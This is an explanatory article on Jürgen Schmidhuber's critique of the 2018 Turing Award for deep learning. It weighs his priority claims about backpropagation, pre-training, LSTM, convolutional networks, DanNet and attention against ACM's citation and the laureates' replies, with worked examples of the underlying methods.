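# Jürgen Schmidhuber's critique of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning

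## The award and the report against it

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, gave its 2018 Turing Award to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Many people call the award the Nobel Prize of computing. In a June 2020 report, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that other researchers had already published much of the work ACM praised, in some cases decades earlier, and that the three laureates had failed to cite them. Members of his own group are prominent among those researchers.

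### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program made up of many simple computing units called neurons, which stand in layers. Numbers enter at the input layer (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, for example), pass through one or more hidden layers and leave the output layer as an answer, such as the label "cat". Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the one affects the other. In the simplest network a single output neuron multiplies every input by its weight and adds the products:

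y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Most artificial neurons today then apply a non-linear function to this sum, which lets a network with several layers compute things that a single layer cannot. A "deep" network has many layers.

Training is the search for good weights. The programmer supplies examples, each with an input and the wanted output t. The training program runs the network on them, adds up the squared errors, E = Σ(y − t)², and calculates for each weight how much E would change if that weight changed slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces E, and starts again:

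w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size, and the procedure is called gradient descent. The slopes ∂E/∂w are hard to compute in a deep network because a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass.

The simplest case, the one-output network above, is the method of least squares, as Schmidhuber notes in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805, and statisticians know it as linear regression. Schmidhuber counts it as the first neural network because the mathematics is identical. He often identifies methods by their equations rather than by the names their authors gave them.

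### What ACM credited to the laureates

ACM (2019) announced the award on 27 March 2019. It carries a $1 million prize, with funding from Google, where Hinton then worked while also holding a university post. LeCun had a similar arrangement with Facebook. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* reproduces the one-line formal citation, which honours the three for conceptual and engineering breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

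The longer announcement lists nine technical accomplishments, three for each laureate, which ACM described as a selection. This list is the main target of Schmidhuber's critique.

| Laureate | Accomplishment | What ACM credited him with |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Backpropagation | Showing, in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, that the algorithm lets networks find their own internal representations of data |
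| Hinton | Boltzmann machines | Inventing them in 1983 with Terrence Sejnowski, as one of the first kinds of network to learn representations in hidden neurons |
| Hinton | Better convolutional networks | Improving them in 2012, with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, through rectified linear neurons (which output zero for any negative sum) and dropout (which switches neurons off at random during training); almost halving the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
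| Bengio | Probabilistic models of sequences | Combining neural networks in the 1990s with statistical models such as hidden Markov models; AT&T and NCR used the ideas in a system for reading handwritten cheques |
| Bengio | Word embeddings and attention | Representing the meaning of a word as a long list of numbers, in a paper of 2000; later, with his group, a form of attention, by which a network weights parts of its input according to their relevance |
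| Bengio | Generative adversarial networks (GANs) | Developing, with Ian Goodfellow, a scheme in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data |
| LeCun | Convolutional networks | Developing, in the 1980s, networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image; being the first to train one on images of handwritten digits |
| LeCun | Improvements to backpropagation | Proposing an early version, deriving it cleanly and describing two ways to speed up learning |
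| LeCun | A broader vision of neural networks | Studying how networks learn hierarchies of features; proposing, with Léon Bottou, that programmers build learning systems from modules and let software work out the derivatives; designing networks for structured data such as graphs |

ACM used verbs of different strength to credit the laureates, and in a priority dispute the verb determines what a critic has to prove. ACM wrote that Hinton "invented" Boltzmann machines and LeCun "developed" convolutional networks, so an earlier example of either would count directly against ACM. On backpropagation, it wrote only that Hinton and his co-authors "demonstrated" what the algorithm could do. An earlier publication of the algorithm by someone else does not contradict that statement, but a reader could easily take Hinton for the inventor because ACM listed the item under his name and mentioned no predecessor.

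The text around the list makes broader claims. ACM's president, Cherri Pancake, said that the laureates had "laid the foundation" for the recent advances in deep learning. The announcement also dates the introduction of neural networks, as a tool for recognising patterns and simulating intelligence, to the 1980s. Schmidhuber objects that such networks are far older, and he is right. Frank Rosenblatt had a pattern classifier of this kind, the perceptron, in 1958. *Neural Net Worth*, an article written for the same award in ACM's own magazine, Communications of the ACM, also supports him. It opens with Hinton as a graduate student in 1972, when neural networks had already fallen into disrepute, and mentions Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on perceptrons.

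ACM's list does not include pre-training, in which a network learns first from unlabelled data and then from the task itself. Schmidhuber and the laureates had already clashed over this method in 2015.

### The critic and his stake

Schmidhuber is a leading researcher in the field whose history he disputes. His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), which he published with his former student Sepp Hochreiter in 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that some of its connections loop back, so earlier inputs affect how it handles later ones. Its design lets it retain information over long sequences. In the 2010s it became the dominant technique for many language tasks. Since 1995 Schmidhuber has been a director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland.

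ACM's 2019 announcement does not mention LSTM, though it names speech recognition and machine translation among the technologies that deep learning had advanced. By Schmidhuber's count, Google's 2016 paper on its translation system mentions LSTM at least 50 times.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, an essay on what he calls his team's "miraculous year" of 1990–91, wrote that the team's networks had revolutionised machine learning, and that many of the ideas behind the revolution came out within twelve months at the Technical University of Munich. In his 2022 history, he concedes that writing about a field he helped to shape seems to imply a conflict of interest. He answers that he appears to know the history better than others do and so has a duty to record it, and that later historians can correct any bias. He also points to his letters to *Science* and *Nature* about credit for the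 aeroplane, the telephone and the computer, where his own laboratory has nothing to gain.

Schmidhuber has a conflict of interest, but it does not affect all his claims equally. Many of the people he wants ACM to credit are from outside his group: Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland for backpropagation, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan for convolutional networks, and Alexey Ivakhnenko in Soviet Ukraine for deep learning itself. He also gives dates and references for his claims, so anyone with the old papers can check them.

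### From the *Nature* critique to the 2021 report

The dispute began years before the award. In 2014 Schmidhuber circulated a survey of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. The version from that October runs to 88 pages and has 888 references (Schmidhuber, 2014). The following year LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a nine-page survey, "Deep Learning", in *Nature*.

Schmidhuber (2015) replied to the *Nature* survey in June with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. The "conspiracy" was the laureates' joke about themselves, which he took from an interview with LeCun. He complained that the three "heavily cite each other" and pass over the pioneers, and he made nine points, most of them with names and years. The first concerns Ivakhnenko, whom the survey does not mention. In 1965, Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a working method for training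 deep networks. It adds layers one at a time, fits each by regression, and then uses separate data to prune the neurons that do not help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. The other points cover the origins of backpropagation, the revival of deep networks around 2006, pre-training, the shift back to purely supervised training, convolutional networks on graphics chips, speech recognition, networks with external memory, and networks that learn where to look.

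Schmidhuber's own group produced some or all of the neglected work in each of the last six of the nine points. The first three rely only on work by other people.

Schmidhuber observed that the *Nature* survey's account of how interest in deep networks revived refers only to its authors' own laboratories, and that its references on unsupervised learning are almost all to papers they had co-written. Lack of space does not explain these choices, though it could account for some of the other omissions, since a nine-page survey has no room for 888 references and must leave out most of the field's history.

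Schmidhuber's next long critique came after the Turing Award but concerned the 2019 Honda Prize, a Japanese technology award given to Hinton. He posted it on 21 April 2020 in reply to Honda's press release. Synced (2020), an AI industry news outlet, reported that the critique ran to 6,300 words and that he had found six "false and/or misleading attributions" in Honda's text, including one about the invention of backpropagation. Schmidhuber granted that Hinton had made significant contributions but objected that Honda had credited Hinton with fundamental inventions by others. He suggested that Honda had little chance of learning about the earlier work because Hinton's most visible papers did not mention it. Hinton answered this critique publicly.

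The report on the Turing Award followed two months later. In the references to his 2022 history, Schmidhuber lists it as "Critique of 2018 Turing Award for Drs. Bengio & Hinton & LeCun", dated 25 June 2020, and describes it as a precursor of a larger work. This was the 2021 report "Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning", number IDSIA-77-21 in his laboratory's series of technical reports.

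*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), the published form of the laureates' Turing Lecture, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2021. It discusses how networks can learn the rich internal representations needed for vision and language understanding. Schmidhuber then expanded his report to criticize the paper as well as the award.

He kept revising. In a message to a machine-learning mailing list on 29 June 2022, Schmidhuber (2022), in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, announced version 3 and asked readers to send him corrections and missing references, as they had for his earlier survey. He called the report a "point-for-point critique" of ACM's justification for the award, together with a critique of the lecture. Four of the items he picked out from the new version were:

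- the recurrent architecture that the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s, which Shun-Ichi Amari turned into a learning network in 1972;
- Rosenblatt's networks of around 1960, with a hidden layer of fixed random weights;
- Amari's use of gradient descent to train deep networks, from 1967;
- Fukushima's rectified linear units of 1969 and his convolutional architecture of 1979.

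None of the four is his own group's work. He did not specify which of them were new to version 3, and the description "point-for-point" also comes from the expanded report, so the format and any given argument of the 2022 report may not date back to June 2020. Anything about the Turing Lecture must be later than the 2020 report, which came out a year before the lecture.

### The rule of credit and the charges

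Schmidhuber opened the 2015 critique by arguing that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, even if someone else deserves credit for popularising it. In his view, a researcher who reinvents a known method in good faith has done nothing wrong at first, but on learning of the earlier work must "at least make it clear later". He took this model from mathematics, where someone who proves a new theorem has to acknowledge if the proof technique resembles someone else's.

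Few scientists would dispute this in principle, but it is hard to decide when two methods are the same. Schmidhuber sometimes applies a strict test. When people dismiss backpropagation as nothing but the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676, he replies that it is an efficient way of applying the chain rule to large networks, and that nobody published it until 1970. By this test, an efficient procedure can be an invention even when the mathematics behind it is three centuries old. At other times he applies a looser test. In 2015, he described the laureates' pre-training as "very similar in spirit and justification" to his own of the early 1990s. Similarity in spirit is a good reason to cite a paper, but a much weaker reason to call its author the inventor of what came later. The laureates could fairly ask him to judge their work by the test he applies to backpropagation.

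The rule is also compatible with the award itself. ACM's citation honours breakthroughs that made neural networks "a critical component of computing", and a populariser, or an engineer who got an old idea to work, can meet that description. Schmidhuber's case is therefore strongest against particular sentences in the announcement. Publication dates alone cannot settle whether the three deserved a prize.

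Schmidhuber brings three charges, which need different evidence. One is that ACM credited inventions to the wrong people. Readers can test this by comparing ACM's statement with an older publication. The laureates' conduct matters here only if they made the claim themselves, and Schmidhuber has looked for such cases too. On 15 May 2020, about six weeks before the 2020 report, he saved a copy of a web page on which Bengio wrote that in 1995 he had "introduced" the use of several time scales to help recurrent networks learn. In response, Schmidhuber cites his own publications from 1991 to 1993.

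Schmidhuber's charge that the laureates omitted citations rests on their reference lists, so it is easy to check whether they cited a particular paper. Judging whether they should have cited it requires considering how similar the two works are and whether the later authors could reasonably have known of the earlier one.

Failure to correct an omission is the most serious of the charges and the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence that a laureate knew about the omitted work. Schmidhuber's best example concerns a 1994 paper by Bengio and two colleagues on why recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant events. Hochreiter had reached what Schmidhuber calls essentially identical results in 1991, in a diploma thesis in German, which researchers abroad could easily have missed. But in 2001 Bengio and Hochreiter wrote a chapter on the problem together, with Schmidhuber as another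 co-author. According to Schmidhuber, Bengio later published work that cited the 1994 paper and not the thesis, including an encyclopedia article in 2008. If the reference lists confirm this, Bengio cannot claim that he didn't know about the thesis when he left it out of this later work.

There is no such joint publication for most of the other disputed papers, so the evidence that the laureates had been told about them has to come from the critiques themselves. Hinton's reply to the Honda critique shows that he knew of its objections by 2020, more than a year before the Turing Lecture appeared.

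## Backpropagation, pre-training and speech recognition

Much of the dispute concerns backpropagation, because nearly all of today's networks use it to learn. A network with two weights is enough to show how it works.

### A backward pass by hand

A simple example network has one input x, one hidden neuron, one output y and no non-linear functions. The hidden neuron computes h = w₁x and the output is y = w₂h, so y = w₂w₁x. If x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the forward pass gives h = 2 and y = 6. If the target output t is 5, y is too high by 1, and the loss L = (y − t)²/2 is 0.5.

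The backward pass starts from the output:

- ∂L/∂y = y − t = 1
- ∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y × h = 1 × 2 = 2
- ∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y × w₂ = 1 × 3 = 3
- ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × x = 3 × 1 = 3

The slopes are therefore 3 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights to 1.97 and 2.98. The output drops to about 5.87 and the loss to about 0.38.

The third line avoids repeated work by computing the hidden neuron's slope once, so every earlier weight can reuse it. This makes little difference with two weights, but a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons has 100¹⁰ paths from each input to the output, and the chain rule written out in full has a term for every path. Backpropagation gets the same answer by visiting each connection once, including just 90,000 between those hidden layers.

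Numerical analysts call this backward calculation the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who wrote in 1982 that calculating a function of n variables and its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as calculating the function alone, not n + 1 times as much, as people expect. This supports Schmidhuber's view that the algorithm is an invention in its own right and more than the chain rule.

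### Who published what

| Year | Author | What the work contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | Henry Kelley; Arthur Bryson | Slopes for control problems, computed backwards from stage to stage: a precursor |
| 1962 | Stuart Dreyfus | A derivation of the control method from the chain rule alone |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | The general, efficient algorithm, with computer code but no neural networks |
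| 1974 | Paul Werbos | A Harvard thesis that applied the method to a statistical forecasting model |
| 1982 | Paul Werbos | The first published application to neural networks, by Schmidhuber's account |
| 1985–86 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | A reinvention, with experiments in which hidden neurons learned useful representations |

Kelley and Bryson wanted to find the best sequence of control commands, such as those for a spacecraft. They worked backwards through the stages of the process to see how an early command affects the final result. Dreyfus, who had helped develop this method, argued in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990) that training a neural network is a standard problem of this kind once all the training cases are joined into one large network.

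Schmidhuber considers the control work only a precursor to backpropagation. Its method passed derivatives back from each stage to the previous one through standard matrix calculations, did not handle links that skip stages, and was no more efficient when most of the possible links were missing. These differences are real, but they matter little for a plain network, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer and no others, because the method is then nearly the same as backpropagation.

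Linnainmaa wanted to know how much the small rounding error from each operation in a long computer calculation would affect the final result; he was not trying to train anything. He computed these effects as derivatives, working backwards from the result. His 1970 master's thesis was in Finnish; Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, directs readers to chapters 6 and 7 and to FORTRAN code on pages 58–60. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976 and did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, so it drew little response.

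Griewank is a useful check on Schmidhuber because he came to the history from numerical computing and does not mention Rumelhart or Hinton. He confirms that Linnainmaa had the reverse mode, but says that several people in various fields proposed it "since the late 1960s, if not earlier". One of them, Gerardi Ostrowski, used it for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa. Linnainmaa still published first, since the Ostrowski publication that Griewank cites dates from 1971, a year later. Griewank himself rediscovered the method in 1987. Since so many people found it independently, it is plausible that Rumelhart did too.

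Applying the algorithm to neural networks was a further step because early networks used neurons that output either 0 or 1. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so there is no useful gradient to propagate. *The Backstory of Backpropagation*, an online essay that draws on interviews with the pioneers, quotes Bernard Widrow, who tried and failed to train two layers at once in the 1960s. He said his group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

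Werbos saw around 1971 that smooth neurons would solve the problem. By his own account, his thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and then found it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by using it to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. In 1978 he published an article that announced the technique, but the appendix that explained it was cut because of page limits.

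Who invented backpropagation depends partly on what the word means. Werbos later described its core as a way to calculate derivatives in any large system built from differentiable parts, with many uses outside neural networks. Linnainmaa was the first to publish that method, but Werbos has the better claim if the word means a way to train neural networks. *The Backstory of Backpropagation* prefers Werbos because his work also influenced later researchers, whereas almost nobody cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s. Under Schmidhuber's rule of credit, that influence is a reason to give Werbos a different kind of credit without taking away Linnainmaa's.

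### Hinton's answer and ACM's sentence

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented backpropagation as a "new learning procedure". Their four references include nothing by Linnainmaa or Werbos, though they credited David Parker and Yann LeCun in the text with finding variants independently.

The experiments were the paper's lasting contribution. In one, a network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, from triples such as a person, the relation "has aunt" and the aunt's name. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input held no information about who resembled whom. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, the network answered the remaining four correctly. Some of its hidden neurons encoded nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the training data didn't label these features.

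Hinton answered the charge about backpropagation in 2020, after the Honda critique. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* reproduces his reply. He said he had never claimed to have invented the method, and that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields. He said the group failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history when it first published. He did claim to be "the person to clearly demonstrate" that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he believed this demonstration made it popular.

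*The Backstory of Backpropagation* recounts an interview from the 1990s, long before this dispute, that supports Hinton's account of the invention. In it, Hinton said that Rumelhart told him of the method in 1982 and that he replied it wouldn't work. Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines before he came back to it. His claim to the demonstration is less secure, because the credit seems to belong to the group. Rumelhart was the first author of the 1986 paper, and he recalled that he and Hinton had decided together to write it and had run "a whole bunch of experiments" for it.

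Schmidhuber's first reply is that those who republished backpropagation in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work even in later surveys, so their ignorance in 1986 does not excuse them. This is his best point against Hinton. Griewank's history came out in 2012. Schmidhuber (2014) went back to the papers of the 1960s and 1970s for *Who invented backpropagation?* and posted a summary to a machine-learning mailing list. The laureates' 2015 survey in *Nature* still left out Linnainmaa. Rumelhart was more open about the lapse, saying that perhaps "we should have done better scholarship".

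In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training networks with many layers all at once by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small group of examples. He and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two trainable layers to separate classes that no single layer can separate. Schmidhuber says that this network learned useful internal representations about two decades before Rumelhart's did. Rumelhart accepted that Amari might have had the idea but said that he "didn't do anything with it". That is too harsh if Saito's experiment worked as Schmidhuber describes, though Rumelhart's group offered much more in 1986 than a single small experiment.

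ACM wrote that Hinton, in a 1986 book chapter with Rumelhart and Williams, "demonstrated that the backpropagation algorithm allowed neural nets to discover their own internal representations". Hinton claims almost exactly the same for himself. Schmidhuber likewise wrote in his 2022 history that Rumelhart and his colleagues "demonstrated" that a known method can yield useful representations. All three accounts agree on the main fact, and ACM's only fault is that it named no predecessor. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a third-party source, found that backpropagation became popular mainly through Rumelhart's group. It relies on Griewank and Schmidhuber for the earlier inventors, so it adds no independent evidence about them.

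### Deep networks without backpropagation

ACM adds that the 1986 work let networks solve problems people had thought beyond their reach. Schmidhuber replies that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa began training deep networks in 1965, four years before Minsky and Papert's book persuaded many researchers that networks were a dead end.

Backpropagation starts with a complete network and adjusts the weights in every layer together. Ivakhnenko and Lapa instead built their network one layer at a time. They fitted and pruned each layer, then fixed it and used its outputs as the inputs to the next. No error signal travelled back to earlier layers, so training the fifth layer could not change the neurons in the first. However, their method used the data to choose the number of layers and neurons, which backpropagation does not do.

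This work refutes the idea that deep networks began in the 1980s, but it has no bearing on who invented backpropagation, which is a different algorithm. ACM's sentence is about what people thought, and researchers who had read Minsky and Papert and had never heard of Ivakhnenko did believe such problems were out of reach. The work therefore does not quite contradict ACM, but it does show that ACM attributed the beliefs of one part of the field to the whole field.

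### Pre-training in 1991 and 2006

Backpropagation alone worked poorly on deep networks for years after 1986, and many researchers came to believe that these networks needed pre-training. Schmidhuber says that he introduced pre-training in 1991 and that others, chiefly Hinton's group, championed it from 2006. The technical comparison below is based on his account.

His 1991 system, the neural history compressor, is a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network reads a sequence, predicts each next item, and passes up only the items it predicted wrongly. A network that reads English, for example, would soon learn that "u" follows "q" and stop passing that "u" on. The network above receives a shorter sequence, in which events far apart in the original are closer together. It learns to predict this sequence in the same way, and so on up the stack. A network trained on labelled examples can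 then work from the compressed version. According to Schmidhuber, by 1993 the compressor had solved tasks requiring more than 1,000 successive computational stages.

Hinton's deep belief networks of 2006 were feedforward (signals travel only from input to output) and suited fixed inputs such as images. Each layer learned a probabilistic model of the activity in the layer below. The whole stack was then trained on labelled data.

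Both methods build the stack one level at a time. Schmidhuber adds that they share a justification, since in both, each level is meant to shorten the description of its input from the level below. In information theory, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, so an event to which the model assigned probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one to which it assigned 1/1024 takes 10. A model that predicts its data well therefore compresses it.

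The later papers should have cited the earlier work, but the procedures are different. The compressor shortens a sequence in time by discarding the inputs it can predict, while a deep belief network has no sequence to shorten and computes a new representation of the entire input at each layer. The learning algorithms also differ, so Hinton's procedure was new by the test Schmidhuber applies to backpropagation.

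Neither method was necessary for the tasks that had made pre-training popular. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group, with Dan Cireșan as lead author, used plain backpropagation to train deep feedforward networks on graphics chips with labelled data alone. The networks set a record on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition. Schmidhuber quotes an earlier claim that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" using plain backpropagation for deep networks. A reviewer called the MNIST result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community".

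Pre-training later returned for language, where unlabelled text is plentiful and labels are scarce. Today's language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, which is closer to Schmidhuber's 1991 objective than to Hinton's 2006 objective. But each model is one large network trained end to end, rather than a stack like those Schmidhuber and Hinton used.

### Vanishing gradients and LSTM

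The two-weight example shows why deep networks had been so hard to train. As the error signal passed back to w₁, w₂ multiplied it by 3. In a deeper network, the signal is multiplied once per layer, and in a recurrent network, once per time step. If the factor is 0.9 each time, the signal shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps and the early weights barely learn, a problem known as vanishing gradients. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable, a problem known as exploding gradients.

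Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 thesis, and Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed it in their 1994 paper. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi emphasised a trade-off in which the gradient vanishes when a recurrent network holds on to information reliably despite noise. This may go beyond Hochreiter's central finding that gradients shrink over long spans.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was the LSTM. It stores information in a memory cell that carries its value from one step to the next with a weight of 1, so an error signal keeps its size as it travels back along the cell over many steps. Learned switches called gates control what enters and leaves the cell. In 1999–2000 Felix Gers and colleagues added a forget gate, which lets the network clear the cell when its contents are out of date.

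### Two routes to speech recognition

Another problem with speech is that nobody has marked which short slices of sound, called frames, belong to which letter of the transcript. A recording may contain hundreds of frames, while its transcript has only a few dozen letters.

In hybrid systems, which date from the late 1980s, a neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how sounds follow one another, assembles the estimates into words. The systems that Hinton and others built between 2009 and 2012 kept this design but used a deep feedforward network, often with pre-training. Training the network required a label for every frame, which usually came from an older recogniser.

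Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group published in 2006, removes the need to label each frame of the training data. At each frame, the network assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. A rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. With three frames, five outputs reduce to "hi" (hhi, hii, hi–, h–i and –hi, where the dash is a blank). Training raises the total probability of all five, and the network learns the alignment itself. The group applied LSTM with CTC to speech in 2007, and in 2009 the combination won three contests in connected handwriting.

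Schmidhuber calls the 2007 work the first superior end-to-end neural speech recognition. "End-to-end" is fair, since one network mapped sound to labels without a hidden Markov model. "Superior" needs a qualification, because the task was to spot keywords, which is much easier than transcribing everything a speaker says. Hybrids of neural networks and hidden Markov models first convinced industry on full transcription, and in 2012 Hinton published a joint paper on them with researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM.

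ACM gave Bengio some of the credit for speech recognition, saying that modern systems extend the concepts in his 1990s work combining neural networks with hidden Markov models. That describes hybrid systems well, although other researchers had been building them since the late 1980s, but it fits LSTM with CTC poorly, even though CTC borrows its method for summing over alignments from hidden Markov models. ACM's omission of LSTM with CTC was hard to defend by the time of the award, because Google had used the combination to improve speech recognition on Android phones in 2015, and the on-device recogniser it introduced in 2019 still relied on LSTM.

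## Convolutional networks, GPUs, attention and adversarial networks

ACM listed convolutional networks twice, once under LeCun and once under Hinton, and Schmidhuber disputes both items. He also claims to have published early forms of attention and of generative adversarial networks, two techniques that ACM listed under Bengio.

### The convolutional network before LeCun

In an ordinary layer, every neuron has its own weight for every pixel, so a network that learns to spot a vertical stroke in the top left corner of an image learns nothing about vertical strokes elsewhere. A convolutional layer instead applies one small grid of weights, perhaps 5 by 5, at every position. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds the products, and the sums form a map of where the pattern occurs. A downsampling layer then shrinks the map by replacing each small block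 of values with a single number, so the exact position of the stroke matters less.

Kunihiko Fukushima alternated these two kinds of layer in the Neocognitron, a network he published in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. He trained it without labels, using a local rule that strengthened the neurons that responded most to a pattern, so no error signal travelled back through the layers.

In 1987, Alex Waibel used backpropagation to train a time-delay network, which recognised phonemes by applying the same weights at successive moments of a speech recording. He did not call it convolutional. Hinton co-authored the 1989 journal paper about it, so LeCun was not the only laureate to work on an early convolutional network.

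LeCun's team published its network for reading handwritten US postcodes later in 1989. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because many connections shared weights. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread 5% of 2,007 new ones. The layout was close to Fukushima's, and Waibel had already trained shared weights by backpropagation. LeCun's contribution was to make the combination work on two-dimensional images from real mail. Schmidhuber likewise credits LeCun's team with "important improvements, especially for images".

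LeCun did acknowledge his predecessors. In a 1998 paper with Léon Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner, he traced the alternating layers to the Neocognitron and discussed time-delay networks. The charge of omission is therefore weak against LeCun, but it is stronger against ACM. ACM wrote that LeCun "developed" convolutional networks, which can mean that he took them further, but most readers would conclude that he invented them. Fukushima had the basic architecture ten years earlier.

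Most later networks also replaced Fukushima's downsampling, which averaged each block of values, with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest. A block of 0, 1, 2 and 9 then becomes 9 instead of 3. Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced max-pooling for speech in 1990, and Juan Weng and colleagues introduced it for images in 1993.

### DanNet and AlexNet

The main parts of the modern convolutional network existed by 1993, but large networks took too long to train. GPUs greatly reduced training time because they perform many multiplications at once, and a convolution repeats the same small calculation all over the image.

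Oh and Jung used a GPU in 2004 to speed up ordinary neural networks by a factor of 20. In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard reported a factor of 4 for shallow convolutional networks that processed documents. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's lab sped up deep ones by a factor of 60 in February 2011.

Schmidhuber calls their network DanNet, after Dan Cireșan. It won a traffic sign recognition contest in August 2011 with an error rate of 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for the human test subjects and 1.69% for LeCun's team, the closest competitor. Schmidhuber describes this as the first superhuman result in a visual recognition contest, which is fair as long as "superhuman" refers to naming isolated signs in small cropped pictures. DanNet also won contests in recognising Chinese handwriting (May 2011), segmenting images (March 2012) and detecting cancer in microscope images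 (September 2012).

The deadline for the cancer contest was 20 days before that of the 2012 ImageNet contest, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with AlexNet. The ImageNet organisers supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a system's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That is about 42% lower, so ACM slightly overstated the improvement when it wrote that the error had almost halved.

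Both systems were deep convolutional networks with max-pooling, trained by backpropagation on GPUs, and both teams averaged the answers of several networks to get their winning results. AlexNet's networks were much larger, and each had to be split across two GPUs. AlexNet also used rectified linear units and dropout, the improvements that ACM singled out. In the AlexNet team's test on a smaller set of images, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped neurons.

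Schmidhuber accepts that both techniques helped but says that neither is really required to win vision contests. DanNet's victories support this claim for the contests it entered. ImageNet may have been different, because the AlexNet paper reports that without dropout the network overfitted badly, learning the training images too closely and doing worse on new ones.

The AlexNet paper cites two papers by Cireșan and colleagues and describes its architecture as somewhat similar to his, so Hinton's group did not hide DanNet. However, it does not cite Fukushima for either the Neocognitron or the rectified linear units he published in 1969. For those units, it cites a 2010 paper from Hinton's own lab. The missing credit for the units is a clear example of what Schmidhuber complains about, because Fukushima's function is identical to the one in AlexNet, and the paper presents it as one of the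 main reasons for the network's success.

The case of dropout is less clear. Schmidhuber calls it a variant of Stephen Hanson's 1990 stochastic delta rule, which the AlexNet paper did not cite either. Hanson's method adds random noise to each weight, while dropout switches off whole neurons. Hanson co-authored the 2018 paper that called dropout a special case of his rule. The methods are similar enough to justify a citation, but dropout still required an idea beyond Hanson's rule.

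Although DanNet came first, many people date the turning point to AlexNet, mainly because of the contest it won, ImageNet. DanNet's traffic-sign contest had 43 categories, designed to be easy to tell apart, whereas ImageNet's 1,000 categories included dozens of breeds of dog. Computer vision researchers followed ImageNet closely, and many of them had spent years refining the hand-designed image features that the runner-up used. AlexNet's margin was also unusually large. In his 2022 history, Schmidhuber lists its improvement as 41.4%, more than DanNet achieved in three of its four victories (the exception was traffic signs, at 68%). Cireșan's group did not present DanNet at the leading computer vision conference until July 2012, five months before the AlexNet paper came out.

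By Schmidhuber's own distinction between inventing and popularising, his lab was the first to show that deep convolutional networks on GPUs could win such contests, and Hinton's lab persuaded the field. ACM credits Hinton with improvements to convolutional networks and the ImageNet result, so DanNet does not contradict its entry. However, ACM's account of how deep learning took over computer vision should include DanNet, which it omits.

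### Fast weights and attention

Early neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed list of numbers before producing any of the translation, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio kept a separate list, or vector, for each source word. Before choosing each word of the translation, their system scores every source vector for relevance, using a small network trained along with the rest. A function called softmax turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

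weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The system then works from the weighted average of the source vectors. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have used a version of this since 2017 to relate the words of a text to one another. For each word, a Transformer computes a key, a value and a query. It scores a word by multiplying its key by the current word's query, entry by entry, and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the Transformer uses to average the values.

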